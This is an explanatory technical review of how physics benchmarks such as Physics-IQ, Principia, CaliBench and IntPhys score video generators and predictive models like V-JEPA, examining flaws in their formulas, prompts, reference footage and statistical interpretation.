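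Rädsch and colleagues also rewrote all the prompts in the form each developer recommends. The new versions describe a locked camera filming in real time and specify that the scene contains only the described objects and actions. Wan 2.2 had responded to the old prompt for a duck sitting still on a table by adding a hand that touched the duck.

In 59 clips, the program had counted movement that was not part of the experiment, such as a tool moving to release a falling object. Rädsch and colleagues removed this movement by freezing the affected part of the picture, or the whole picture once the experiment was over.

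Finally, they changed the formula. The original divides by an average over the whole benchmark, although some experiments repeat much better than others. If two takes of one experiment overlap by 0.9 and two takes of another by 0.3, a generator that matched the second take perfectly would get 0.9/0.678, or 133%, for the first and only 44% for the second. The new score compares each clip with its own second take and caps every ratio at 1:

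clip score = 100 × [S/S* + T/T* + W/W* + E*/E] / 4

The Verified score is the average over all clips. In the invented example it would be 43.8 instead of 49.4, because the pixel error now counts for a quarter. Doubling that error would lower the score by another 3.1 points, compared with 0.8 under the original formula.

Rädsch and colleagues tested six generators, all with a single image as input, and averaged four runs of each.

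| Generator | Original prompts, footage and formula | Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine Video | 32.9 | 34.8 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 29.7 | 33.4 |
| Wan 2.2 | 35.4 | 32.2 |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 21.7 | 29.1 |
| Sora 2 | 12.7 | 26.5 |
| P-Video | 22.5 | 25.3 |

The two rankings agree only moderately. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, was 0.46. Four of the 15 possible pairs of the six generators changed order. Wan 2.2 fell behind Grok and HunyuanVideo, and P-Video fell behind Cosmos3-Nano and Sora 2. The new formula alone didn't change the ranking, so the changes came from the prompts and the footage.

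Wan 2.2's results are a reason to be cautious about high scores. With the original prompts and formula, cleaning the footage lowered its score by 4.3 points, compared with 0.3 to 2.3 points for the other generators. Part of the general drop occurred because the spatiotemporal overlap between real takes rose by about 17% after the cleaning, which lowers every generator's ratio. Rädsch and colleagues infer from Wan 2.2's larger drop that some of its lead had come from movement unrelated to the physics.

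### Why Sora 2's score changed so much

Sora 2 gained the most from better prompts. Rädsch and colleagues also had two earlier sets of Sora 2 videos, one from October 2025, soon after the model's release, and one labelled December 2025. All scores in this table use the original formula and footage, so only the prompts and the date differ. The last two columns show two components of the score.

| Videos from | Prompts | Score | Spatial overlap, % of real takes | Points lost to pixel error |
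|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, one run | original | 42.8 | 55.5 | 0.5 |
| December 2025, one run | original | 13.5 | 27.0 | 4.2 |
| December 2025, one run | improved | 24.7 | 38.5 | 2.6 |
| April 2026, four runs | original | 12.7 | 23.9 | 4.3 |
| April 2026, four runs | improved | 25.3 | 36.5 | 2.5 |

In April 2026, better prompts raised the score from 12.7 to 25.3. Rädsch and colleagues attribute much of the gain to less camera movement. When the camera drifts, the program counts the shifting background as motion. Suppose a real ball's path covers 5% of the picture, and the drift makes the program mark 50% of the picture as moving. Even if the generated ball moves exactly as the real one did, the overlap can't exceed 5/50, or 0.10.

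From the score of 12.7 alone, an experimenter would have ranked Sora 2 far below the other five generators and might have concluded that its network contained very little knowledge of physics. But prompts can't add such knowledge to the network, so at least some of what Sora 2 needed for the higher score was already there, unless the improved prompts gave away the outcomes. Most of the changes to the prompts concerned the camera, the style and the set-up.

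The difference between October and April is larger but harder to interpret. With the same prompts, Sora 2 scored 42.8 in October, more than any of the six generators in the 2026 comparison. There was only one October run, but the April runs varied by less than a point, so a 30-point drop is unlikely to be chance. Rädsch and colleagues don't identify the cause. OpenAI may have changed the settings, the way it rewrites prompts or the network itself. If it changed the network, Sora 2 may have lost some of its ability to predict motion. The October score therefore doesn't prove that the April version had the same knowledge and failed to use it.

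Even the score of 25.3 may underestimate Sora 2. The videos still lost 2.5 points to pixel error, five times as many as in October, possibly because the camera was still moving in some of them. Researchers could check this by measuring how far the background shifts, then score only the clips in which it stays still. Without such a check, a low score is weak evidence that a generator lacks a world model.

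### One recording as the only right answer

After the audit, the benchmark still compares each generated video with a filmed one. *SPAR* (2026), a paper on training generators to obey physics, describes the Verified score as measuring similarity to the reference video, which is more accurate than calling it a measure of physical understanding. Rädsch and colleagues acknowledge that a physically valid video can lose points because it differs from the recording.

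This problem is worst when the generator gets only one image. A still picture of a ball leaving a pipe doesn't show how fast the ball is moving. The ball could roll at half a metre per second or at one without breaking any physical law, but the benchmark rewards only the speed in the recording. Comparing two real takes doesn't correct for this, because the experimenters tried to start the ball the same way both times. A perfect physics simulator that had to guess the speed from the picture could therefore score well below 100.

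Generators usually score higher when given video of the preceding motion instead of a single image. In 2025, video input raised VideoPoet's score from 20.3 to 29.5. *World Models Need a Physical Registry* (2026) lists Verified scores for both kinds of input. MAGI-1 rises from 30.2 with an image to 48.4 with video, and Cosmos 3 Nano rises from 30.2 to 38.8. MiniMax H3 is an exception, scoring 39.8 with an image and 37.7 with video. The gains are consistent with missing information about speed accounting for many of the lost points.

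Even with the speed known, some outcomes depend on chance, and the comparison then favours generators whose videos vary too little. Suppose a bouncing ball comes to rest at different places along a line, with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres. The squared distance between two real balls then averages 5² + 5² = 50 square centimetres. A generator that reproduced this variation exactly would also get 50, but one that always put the ball at the average position would get 25, a better score than a second real ball would get. *What One Sample Cannot See* (2026) examines this effect as a possible reason some generators score higher with fewer denoising steps.

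The same paper reports that in 14 of the 66 experiments, the two takes from the centre camera are identical files. The error between takes, E*, is therefore zero for these clips. Unless the scoring program treats them separately, the Verified formula gives a generator a score of zero for pixel error on these clips, however close its video comes to the recording.

The benchmark can also miss physical errors, because it doesn't check whether energy or momentum is conserved. A test based on conservation laws would catch such errors and accept any speed those laws allow, but a program would have to measure the relevant quantities, which is difficult for splashes and smoke.

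Physics-IQ's experiments also allow a test that doesn't depend on matching one recording. A researcher could compare a generator's two pillow videos and measure whether the pillow sinks further under the kettlebell than under the paper, or check whether the dominoes beyond the duck stay standing when the duck is there and fall when it isn't. The exact speed would matter much less, and a generator that produced the same outcome in both scenes would fail. An average over 198 clips doesn't show these contrasts, although the new clip scores make it easier to find the relevant videos.

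### The newest scores

Scores have risen quickly since the audit. All but the last row of this table use the Verified score.

| System | Score | Input | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2V with Wan 2.2 | 55.0 | image | November 2026 |
| FLUX 3 (large) | 51.1 | image | November 2026 |
| Odyssey 3 Pro | 50.0 | image | November 2026 |
| MAGI-1 | 48.4 | video | October 2026 |
| StrucPhysVideo | 45.5 | image | September 2026 |
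| Cosmos 3 Super | 42.7 | image | September 2026 |
| Highest score at the time of the audit | 62.6 | not stated | June 2026, original formula |

The score of 62.6 isn't comparable with the others. For the six generators in the audit, the new formula raised scores by about 2 to 4 points on the original footage with improved prompts, but it lowered Sora 2's October result from 42.8 to 41.1. The system that scored 62.6 also used V-JEPA 2, Meta's abstract video predictor, to guide generation and choose among several candidate videos. *GEOPHYS* (2026) similarly picks one of 16 candidates for each clip. Such selection can raise a score without changing what the generator has learned.

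*K2V* (2026), which reports the score of 55.0, uses only one attempt per scene, but it adds a separate planner to Wan 2.2. The planner determines the state of the scene at chosen moments, and Wan 2.2 fills in the motion between them. Wan 2.2 scored 32.2 by itself in the audit, so the improvement of almost 23 points is evidence about the whole system, and mostly about the planner, rather than about a world model inside Wan 2.2.

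*StrucPhysVideo* (2026) is closer to a test of what a generator can learn. Its developers trained it on clips selected for visible physical interactions, with captions that describe contact, deformation and changes of state in the order they occur. It scored 2.8 points higher than Cosmos 3 Super and ranked first among the 17 models compared, using a leaderboard snapshot from 16 September. Better training data may have taught it more about motion, or made it better at following the kind of description the benchmark provides.

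Prompts still make a large difference. Cosmos 3 Nano's published score is 37.3 with prompts that the language model Claude Opus 5 expanded into NVIDIA's recommended format, compared with 30.2 without the expanded prompts. Rädsch and colleagues gained only about one point from a similar expansion, so the generation settings may explain part of the difference.

The benchmark's clips are also public, so developers can train on them. *World Models Need a Physical Registry* tested how much this could help in a controlled experiment. It trained Cosmos 2.5, a 2-billion-parameter generator, on the 66 clips from the centre camera and tested it on the same experiments filmed from the left and right. The generator scored 41.3 after ordinary training, compared with 30.7 without this training, though the lower score covers all three views. It may have remembered how the experiments end, or it may just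 have learned to keep the camera still. Testing it on new, unpublished experiments filmed in the same style would distinguish between these explanations.

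## Principia and the test of two objects under one law

Physics-IQ can give a lower score to a video that obeys physical laws because it differs from the reference recording. Other tests use no reference recording and check whether the motion obeys a law. But laws of motion use metres and seconds, while distance and time in a generated clip can be measured only in pixels and frames.

Suppose a ball 10 pixels wide in a generated video falls 300 pixels from rest in 24 frames. Its acceleration is g = 2h/t², where h is the height of the fall and t is its duration. If the ball is 6.7 centimetres across, like a tennis ball, it fell about 2 metres. At 24 frames per second the fall took one second, so g is 4.0 m/s², less than half of Earth's 9.81. If the generator was imitating footage slowed to half speed, the fall took half a second and g is 16 m/s². For a ball the size of a basketball, the same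 measurements give 14 or 58 m/s². A tilted camera adds another error because it makes the fall look shorter. An experimenter who gets the wrong value for g therefore can't tell whether the generator's physics is wrong or the assumed scale, playback speed or camera angle is.

### Apparent gravity in the 2025 study

In *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear*, Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2025) measured apparent gravity in six generators. They rendered 75 starting images of sports balls between 0.5 and 4 metres above the ground, had each generator make four videos from each image, and timed the falls. Assuming the videos' nominal frame rates were correct, they found average accelerations from 1.51 m/s² for Cosmos 14B to 2.27 m/s² for Veo 3. Gravity on the Moon is about 1.6 m/s². Adding the height, the ball's diameter, the camera position and the strength of gravity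 to the prompt helped little. Wan 5B's average rose from 1.81 to 2.06 m/s², but Veo 3's dropped from 2.27 to 1.63 m/s².

The researchers then checked whether each generator simply slowed all motion by the same factor. In 30 of the scenes, Veo 3's falls took 2.12 times as long as real ones on average. Dividing the times in the other 45 scenes by 2.12 brought Veo 3's average gravity to 9.39 m/s², close to the true value. But the values for single videos still ranged from 1.26 to 29.11, with the middle half between 4.17 and 13.69. The other generators varied at least as much, so one correction per generator wasn't enough.

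Correcting each scene separately, with the correction taken from two of its videos and applied to the other two, narrowed the middle half of Veo 3's values to between 8.60 and 11.10. Thozhiyoor and colleagues write that this brought no substantial improvement, which is true of most of the generators but not of Veo 3, whose timing errors were largely repeatable for a given scene. The narrower range doesn't show that Veo 3 had the right law, because a correction based on each scene's true fall time also hides any error that depends on height.

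Clip length may have caused part of the problem. In *Motion Without State*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) generated videos of a ball rolling down the same track in clips of 3, 5 and 8 seconds. In three of the four generators they tested this way, the time the ball took increased almost in proportion to the length of the clip. Apparent gravity was 5.6 to 7.3 times higher in the 3-second clips than in the 8-second ones.

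Most of the clips in the 2025 study lasted about two seconds. If a generator made every fall last 1.5 seconds, the apparent gravity for a drop of height h would be 2h/1.5², which is 0.44 m/s² for half a metre and 3.6 m/s² for 4 metres. The average over all heights would be 2.0 m/s², about what the study found. Nobody has shown that the generators did this, but it would explain why the averages were so low and why no single clock correction worked.

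### Two balls in one clip

To get rid of the unknown units, Thozhiyoor and colleagues put two identical balls at different heights in one picture. If both fall under the same gravity, then h₁ = ½gt₁² and h₂ = ½gt₂², and dividing one equation by the other gives

h₁/h₂ = (t₁/t₂)²

Gravity, pixel size and frame duration all cancel if the balls are equally far from the camera and the playback speed is constant. Such a relation between two objects' motions, which must hold whatever the camera, scale or frame rate, is a relational invariant.

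An even simpler version of the test checks how far the upper ball has fallen in the frame where the lower ball lands. If both balls start falling together, they should have fallen the same distance at every moment, even if the clip switches to slow motion halfway through. In 50 scenes, Thozhiyoor and colleagues measured how many frames late the upper ball was in covering the distance the lower ball fell.

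| Generator | Average delay of upper ball (frames) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmos 2B | −2.8 | −35 to 23 |
| Cosmos 14B | 4.0 | −36 to 30 |
| Wan 5B | −4.2 | −35 to 30 |
| Wan 14B | 2.2 | −14 to 16 |
| Veo 3 | 6.7 | −42 to 28 |
| Wan 5B with gravity adapter | −1.0 | −8 to 4 |

At 24 frames per second, Veo 3's average delay is more than a quarter of a second. Slow motion can't explain the delay, because it would slow both balls equally. A prompt that leaves gravity unspecified can't explain it either, because no value of gravity would make one ball lag behind the other.

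Thozhiyoor and colleagues conclude that the two balls experience different accelerations. But a ball that hovered briefly and then fell correctly would produce the same delay. Hovering is also a physical error, because nothing holds the balls up in the starting images, but it is a different error from falling at the wrong rate.

The adapter in the last row is a small add-on to Wan 5B, trained on 100 rendered clips of single falling balls. It raised apparent gravity from 1.81 to 6.43. Faster falls take fewer frames, which alone would shrink the delays by a factor of about √(6.43/1.81), or 1.9. Their range shrank from 65 frames to 12, a factor of 5.4, although no training clip contained two balls. So the adapter made the falls more consistent as well as faster. Thozhiyoor and colleagues take the small amount of training as a sign that Wan already had most of the relevant knowledge but gave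 it too little weight. That is plausible, but a large network might also be able to learn a simple motion from 100 examples.

### Eight relations and one score

The same group extended the method in *Principia* (Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues, September 2026). They filmed pairs of objects in eight kinds of experiment. For example, they machined a solid and a hollow cylinder to match in mass and outer radius. They used mechanical guides to release most pairs at the same instant. They then edited backgrounds and lighting to make 529 scenes from the 401 they filmed. Each generator gets a description of the experiment and the first frame, with hands and release mechanisms painted out.

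For each experiment there are two quantities, F₁ and F₂, that have to be equal if both objects obey the same law. The score is

S = 1 − |F₁ − F₂| / (|F₁| + |F₂|)

Suppose one ball starts twice as high as the other and both land in the same frame. The ratio of the heights, F₁, is 2, but the squared ratio of the times, F₂, is 1, so the score is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. This is generous for an impossible clip, in which the upper ball accelerates twice as fast as the lower one. In general, if one quantity is r times the other, the score is 2/(1 + r), so even a threefold mismatch scores 0.5.

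The last column of the next table extends this example to the other experiments, giving the score for a clip in which the two objects behave identically despite a 2:1 difference in height, length or mass. In the table, t is time, h is drop height, r is rebound height, T is period, l is length, x is stretch and m is mass. The constant k describes how far a cylinder's mass lies from its axis. It is ½ for a solid cylinder and approaches 1 for a hollow one with a thin wall.

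| Experiment | Relation that must hold | Score if the pair behaves identically |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity: balls from two heights | h₁/h₂ = (t₁/t₂)² | 0.67 |
| Restitution: how high they bounce | √(r₁/h₁) = √(r₂/h₂) | 0.83 |
| Friction: blocks of different mass slide down a ramp | t₁ = t₂ | 1.00 |
| Rotational inertia: solid and hollow cylinders roll | t₁/t₂ = √((1 + k₁)/(1 + k₂)) | at least 0.93 |
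| Pendulums of two lengths | T₁/T₂ = √(l₁/l₂) | 0.83 |
| Springs with two masses | x₁/x₂ = m₁/m₂ | 0.67 |
| Projectile: balls launched from two heights | the higher one lands further away | 0 |
| Momentum: balls hit blocks | the harder-hit or lighter block moves further | 0 |

A generator that moves everything in unison scores well on the friction test, because blocks of different mass should arrive together. It also loses little on the cylinder test. A thin-walled cylinder takes only about 15% longer than a solid one, so a clip with no difference between them scores at least 0.93. The real recordings averaged 0.936 on this test, which means measurement error in real clips is about as large as the effect. A good score for rotational inertia is therefore almost no evidence that a generator distinguishes the two cylinders.

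### The results and what an average means

| Experiment | Wan2.2-14B | Omni | Veo 3.1 | Wan2.2-5B | Cosmos-2.5-14B | Cosmos-2.5-2B | Real videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.93 |
| Restitution | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.98 |
| Friction | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| Rotational inertia | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.94 |
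| Pendulum | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.90 |
| Spring | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| Projectile | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Momentum | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| Overall | 0.419 | 0.409 | 0.379 | 0.205 | 0.199 | 0.148 | 0.95 |

The open model Wan2.2-14B ranked first, narrowly ahead of Google's Omni and Veo 3.1. Omni's two highest scores were on friction and rotational inertia, where moving both objects in unison raises the score, and its gravity score was much lower.

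All six generators scored around 0.8 on VBench, a standard benchmark of visual quality. Because their visual quality was almost the same, the data can't show whether physical accuracy improves with it, and so can't establish Thozhiyoor and colleagues' claim that the two are nearly independent.

Many averages in the table are lower than the score for a pair that moves identically, and this has a simple cause. Before applying the formula, the scoring program checks whether the objects move in roughly the right direction. In most experiments it looks only at vertical movement, and at least 90% of the frames with noticeable movement have to go the right way. The main text of the paper says that Thozhiyoor and colleagues filter out clips that fail, which would normally mean leaving them out of the average. According to the appendix, they give these clips a score of 0. So

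average = share of clips that pass the check × average score of those clips

The published averages don't show how Veo 3.1 got its 0.52 for gravity. It could be that 56% of its clips were as accurate as real footage and the rest failed the check, in which case the generator would have a usable rule for falling in most scenes. It could also be that in 78% of the clips both balls landed together even though one fell from twice the height of the other, and the other 22% failed. In that case it would have no usable rule.

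Only scores of zero can realistically explain the weakest results. Without them, Cosmos-2.5-2B could average 0.04 on rotational inertia only if it typically got the ratio of the arrival times wrong by a factor of more than 40, in clips of 93 frames. In the example that Thozhiyoor and colleagues show, both cylinders stay where they are. The momentum scores are also far below the roughly 50% that a generator would get by choosing at random which of the two blocks moves further. In one Cosmos-2.5-14B clip, the balls jump onto the blocks and barely move them.

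An overall score of 0.419 therefore reflects both how often a generator carries out the experiment at all and how well the pair then obeys the law. Missing objects, invented objects and severe deformations also lower the score, and Thozhiyoor and colleagues acknowledge that they don't separate these from errors in physics. A generator that fails to start a cylinder rolling has failed as a simulator, but this is weak evidence about whether it has a rule for how cylinders roll. The benchmark would be much more informative if it reported the share of clips that passed the check and the average score among them.

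Camera movement is a smaller problem for Principia than for Physics-IQ. Adding an artificial sideways pan of 10% to real videos hardly changed most scores. Only the projectile score fell sharply, from 1.00 to 0.42.

### Does a larger model do better?

In tests by Thozhiyoor and colleagues, the larger versions of Wan and Cosmos had higher average scores than the smaller ones, although the paper concludes that making a network larger does not improve its physical consistency. The larger Wan scored about twice as high as the smaller one and did better on every experiment except momentum, where both were close to zero. The average for Cosmos rose from 0.148 to 0.199. The larger Cosmos did better on friction (0.32, up from 0.08), rotational inertia and pendulums, but worse on restitution (0.18, down from 0.27) and slightly worse on gravity.

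Because of the zeros, some of the gains may only mean that the larger models get objects moving more reliably. The two Wan models also differ in design as well as size. Li and colleagues list the larger one as a mixture of experts, which uses only part of the network at a time, with 14 billion of its 27 billion parameters active. The comparison supports the view that size helps unevenly, and even the best result is far below that of real footage.

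The 2025 study's stronger claim, that larger models did worse on gravity, doesn't fit its two-ball results for Wan. The larger Wan model had a smaller average delay and less than half the range of the smaller one.

### What a relational test leaves out

Both balls in a clip could fall under lunar gravity and the clip would still get full marks. This is deliberate, but it means a relational test can't show whether a generator produces the physics a user asked for. *PhysWeep* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) tested this with single objects in three open generators. It asked CogVideoX-5B for projectiles under gravity of different strengths and measured the curvature of their paths. The measured gravity hardly changed with the requested value and depended mostly on the seed, the number that fixes the random starting noise. Each seed gave a smooth, convincing path with its own wrong value for gravity.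 DynamiCrafter did much the same with bouncing balls, although only a quarter of those clips were good enough to measure. Averaging over seeds would have been misleading, since the average describes a gravity that no single clip had.

Principia also uses only a few moments from each clip. A ball that drifted down at constant speed could pass the gravity test if it landed in the right frame. A test would have to track the ball throughout its fall to catch this error.

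Li and colleagues tested generators with a ball on a bumpy track that sloped downwards. Slow motion would reduce the effects of the bumps and the overall slope on the ball's speed by the same factor. In videos from nine recent generators, the ball sped up and slowed down over the bumps roughly as it should, but the overall slope gave it at most 31% of the expected acceleration. A uniform change in playback speed cannot produce both results.

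Another test adds a hump to the track. A ball released from rest can't climb above its starting height, whatever the clip's playback speed or scale. Generated balls crossed 43 of 49 humps that were too high for them, although the prompt said only that the ball moves along the track under gravity. The generators seem to adjust the ball's speed to the slope it is on without accounting for its remaining energy. This is stronger evidence that they lack a general rule for rolling than most of Principia's averages, because the ball did move along the track and the error doesn't depend on a small difference in timing.

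### Conservation laws, everyday experiments and chance

Tragoudaras, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Newtonian Mechanics in Video Generative Models with Real Physical Systems*, use a benchmark called Morpheus to check an object's whole path. The benchmark takes starting frames from about 130 filmed experiments, such as falling balls, pendulums and collisions. One score measures how well the path fits the equation of motion, and the other measures whether conserved quantities stay constant. For a falling ball, these quantities include the horizontal momentum and the energy per unit of mass, ½v² + gy, where v is the speed and y is the height.

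Real videos score at least 0.90 on both measures, while the best generator reached a combined score of 0.66. This generator was a version of Wan2.1 that received the last frame as well as the first, so it only had to fill in the motion between them. A filter gives a conservation score of 0 to clips in which an object vanishes, multiplies or barely moves. It caught 16% of clips from the best model and more than 45% from LTX-Video and PyramidalFlow.

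Morpheus and Principia can give different results for the same clip. If two balls each accelerate steadily, but one at twice the rate of the other, both fit the equation for free fall, and only comparing them exposes the error. *GAUGE* (2026) compared generated motion with measured experiments and similarly found paths that fit an equation well but had the wrong acceleration or period.

Both groups also found evidence that vision-language models are unreliable for such judgments. The best model Thozhiyoor and colleagues tried distinguished pairs that obey the law from rendered violations only about two-thirds of the time. An automatic judge that Tragoudaras and colleagues tested passed only 23.6% of their real recordings.

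The broadest of these benchmarks, *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, October 2026), tests eight generators on 40 tasks, including mechanics, mirrors, melting ice and magnets. Many of the tasks use ratios in which the units cancel. For instance, a projectile launched at 45° that lands at its starting level should rise to a quarter of the horizontal distance it travels. Seedance 2.5 scored highest, with 57.76 out of 100, followed by MiniMax-H3 with 54.89. Synthetic videos made to obey the laws averaged 97.53 on the physics measurements, so the measuring program works at least on clean animations.

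Each video's score is

score = 0.15 × C + 0.85 × P

where C is a vision-language model's rating of whether the clip shows the experiment consistently and P is the measured physics score. If C is below 80, P counts as zero. As in Principia, a low total can therefore mean that the experiment never took place. On melting ice with a stone in it, all eight generators got zero for physics.

Free fall is easier to interpret because every clip passed the consistency check. The average score was 26.61. Consistency contributed between 12 and 15 of those points, which implies a physics score of about 14 to 17 out of 100. The generators nearly always showed a recognisable fall, but the distance rarely grew with the square of time, as it should. All eight generators scored above 93 on connected vessels, where the water has to settle at the same level on both sides. A generator can get this right by reproducing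 how the final state looks, without a rule for how the water moves.

When an outcome is a matter of chance, a single video can't be wrong about it. *CaliBench* (Sadeghi, Seidenschwarz and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks whether outcomes have the right frequencies across 32 videos of each of nine scenes, such as a die roll and a ball dropping through rows of pegs. It measures the error as half the sum of the absolute differences between the observed and expected shares. Veo 3.1's error for dice was 0.83, the same as for a die that always lands on one face, since ½ × (5/6 + 5 × 1/6) = 5/6.

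Across six generators and nine scenes, 44 combinations had enough usable clips to test. In 28 of them, the frequencies in the clips differed significantly from the true ones. Each combination had only 32 videos, so the test could have missed moderate errors in the other 16. Seedance 2.0 had the lowest overall error, 0.39, where 0 is perfect. This score also counts unusable clips as errors, and the double pendulum scene, which almost no generator could draw intact, adds about 0.1 to every generator's total.

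CaliBench penalises generators whose videos vary too little, which a comparison with one recording can reward. Some of the missing variety may come from the way developers draw videos from the network, rather than from the network having learned the wrong odds. Many generators use a setting called guidance, which pushes each video more strongly towards the prompt. Sadeghi and colleagues could change this setting in only one model, and they found that weaker guidance spread the outcomes out more but also produced more broken videos.

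## IntPhys and surprise at impossible events

The motion tests described so far score what a generator draws. Violation of expectation, a method from research on infants, doesn't require the system to draw anything. The experimenter gives it two finished clips, one possible and one impossible, and checks which one it predicts worse.

### From infants to matched clips

Infants can't say what they expect, so developmental psychologists measure how long infants look at a scene. An infant might watch a ball roll behind a screen and come out again, and then watch one that never comes out. Looking longer at the second scene suggests surprise. The scene could also be more attractive for some other reason, so experimenters first let the infant get used to similar scenes.

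Riochet, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2018), in *IntPhys*, turned the method into a benchmark for AI systems. Its computer-rendered clips test three principles:

- object permanence: objects don't appear from nowhere or vanish
- shape constancy: rigid objects keep their shape
- continuity: objects don't jump from one place to another

The clips come in sets of four. In the simplest permanence test, a clip begins with one or two objects. A screen rises in front of them, then drops to reveal one or two objects. A clip is possible if the number stays the same and impossible if it changes.

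All four clips are built from the same two beginnings and two endings. Suppose a system scores each part separately, giving b₁ and b₂ to the beginnings with one and two objects, and e₁ and e₂ to the endings. The totals are then

possible clips: (b₁ + e₁) + (b₂ + e₂)

impossible clips: (b₁ + e₂) + (b₂ + e₁)

These are equal, so a system can't score better by rating crowded scenes as less plausible. It has to relate the end of each video to its beginning.

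In half of the scenarios the change happens in plain view, and comparing neighbouring frames is enough to catch it, but catching a hidden change requires memory. Riochet and colleagues trained a network to predict where objects would be in later frames. On object permanence, it picked the wrong clips in 7% of sets with visible changes and 52% of sets with hidden ones. People who rated single clips online had error rates of 18% to 28% for visible changes and 30% to 47% for hidden ones, depending on the principle.

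### Measuring surprise in a model that predicts

V-JEPA, Meta's abstract video predictor, shows how the measurement works. In training, developers hide parts of a video. An encoder f turns the visible parts into lists of numbers, and a predictor p estimates the numbers that a second encoder g, a slowly updated copy of the first, computes for the hidden parts. To measure surprise, an experimenter gives the model the first C frames of a stretch of video and compares its prediction with what follows:

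surprise = average of |p(f(first C frames)) − g(next N frames)|

The experimenter measures the model's surprise at several points along each clip and averages the results. The clip with the higher average counts as the model's choice for the impossible one, and random guessing would be right half the time.

This procedure does not turn the prediction into a picture. Riochet and colleagues wanted to avoid scoring picture quality because a model could predict an object's position well and still get its colour or texture wrong. When the clips are matched, errors common to both cancel. If background detail contributes 0.40 to the surprise in each clip and a vanished ball adds 0.02 in one of them, the model gets the pair right, even though almost all of its error comes from the background. But any other small difference between the clips could also decide the result.

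### V-JEPA's results

In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) reported that V-JEPA identified the impossible clip in 98% of pairs on IntPhys, 66% on GRASP (another set of rendered clips) and 62% on InfLevel-lab, which uses filmed scenes. They compared it with VideoMAEv2, which predicts missing pixels, and with two multimodal language models, Qwen2-VL-7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Because the language models output text, the researchers asked them which clip was impossible. All three comparison models did little better than networks with random weights.

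The results for individual principles come from a smaller V-JEPA model trained on instructional videos. The table lists the principles on which it did significantly better than untrained networks.

| Benchmark and principle | V-JEPA | Untrained networks |
|---|---|---|
| IntPhys: permanence | 85.7% | 51.4% |
| IntPhys: continuity | 86.3% | 51.2% |
| IntPhys: shape constancy | 83.7% | 51.7% |
| GRASP: support | 98.1% | 58.4% |
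| GRASP: gravity | 74.9% | 55.3% |
| GRASP: permanence | 70.7% | 54.1% |
| GRASP: continuity | 65.0% | 55.0% |
| GRASP: inertia | 62.0% | 54.3% |
| InfLevel-lab: permanence | 72.1% | 52.5% |

V-JEPA showed no significant gain for solidity on either GRASP or InfLevel-lab, for collisions or colour constancy on GRASP, or for gravity on InfLevel-lab. So it was good at detecting that an object had vanished or changed shape, but poor at detecting that one object had passed through another.

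These figures are each model's best, because Garrido and colleagues chose the context length C that gave the highest accuracy for each model and principle. *Time-JEPA* (2026) instead used two frames of context for every GRASP clip, and the original V-JEPA scored 50.7%. Two frames provide very little information, so this doesn't refute the 66%, but it shows how much accuracy depends on the settings.

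Garrido and colleagues also varied the training of V-JEPA, which normally learns by filling in large blocks hidden for the whole length of a video. Hiding random patches instead lowered accuracy on IntPhys by only about 5 points, compared with about 20 on ordinary video classification. Hiding the end of the video as well, which is closer to the test, made the results slightly worse. The source of the footage mattered more than the choice of what to hide. Training only on short clips of hand movements, such as someone throwing something, left the model close to chance, while instructional videos gave the best results of any single source. As little as 128 hours of instructional video was enough for more than 70% accuracy on every IntPhys principle, though the model went through those hours many times.

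The researchers conclude that predicting in a learned, abstract space is the key. Their comparison with VideoMAEv2 only weakly supports this, since VideoMAEv2 learned from different data and was never trained to predict the future. A later result in *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) counts against their conclusion. Cosmos-4B, an NVIDIA model that predicts the latents of an autoencoder built for generating video, scored 85.4% on the original IntPhys, compared with 87.2% for V-JEPA 2. LeCun may still be right that predicting pixels is inefficient, but a model trained to predict what video looks like can do well on this test.

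### The gap between models and people on IntPhys 2

Bordes and colleagues made IntPhys 2 because models had nearly solved the original benchmark. It adds solidity to the three earlier principles, and its scenes are more realistic. Objects stay hidden for longer, sometimes because the camera looks away and back. Each set of four also combines two outcomes with two settings, and the setting determines which outcome is possible. For example, a ball can roll straight on only if the path is clear, and it can bounce off only if a brick is in the way.

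| | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set | Original IntPhys |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | 57.5% | 56.4% | 87.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.6% | 56.1% | 56.4% |
| V-JEPA | 53.8% | 54.7% | 98.3% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 53.8% | 53.5% | 59.4% |
| Cosmos-4B | 49.4% | 48.8% | 85.4% |
| People | 96.4% | 92.4% | not reported |

Even the small lead over chance is uncertain. For the main set, Bordes and colleagues report the best of about a dozen runs with different settings. If a model guessed on all 506 pairs and the runs were independent, the best of twelve runs would average about 53.6%, which is almost exactly what V-JEPA and VideoMAEv2 scored. On the held-out set, where each model had only one run, V-JEPA 2 got 97 of 172 pairs right. A model that guessed would do at least that well about one time in twenty.

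People had a harder task than the predictive models because they judged each clip on its own, but their score is a majority vote of three. If each person were right 90% of the time and their mistakes were independent, the vote would be right 97% of the time. That gain is too small to explain a gap of almost 40 points.

Limited memory may partly explain the failure. Some of these models take in only 16 frames at a time, which covers four seconds at four frames per second. If a screen hides a ball for three seconds, only four frames show what happened before and after. A lower frame rate would cover more time but make the motion jerky. A model could therefore have a usable rule for objects hidden for one second and still fail this test.

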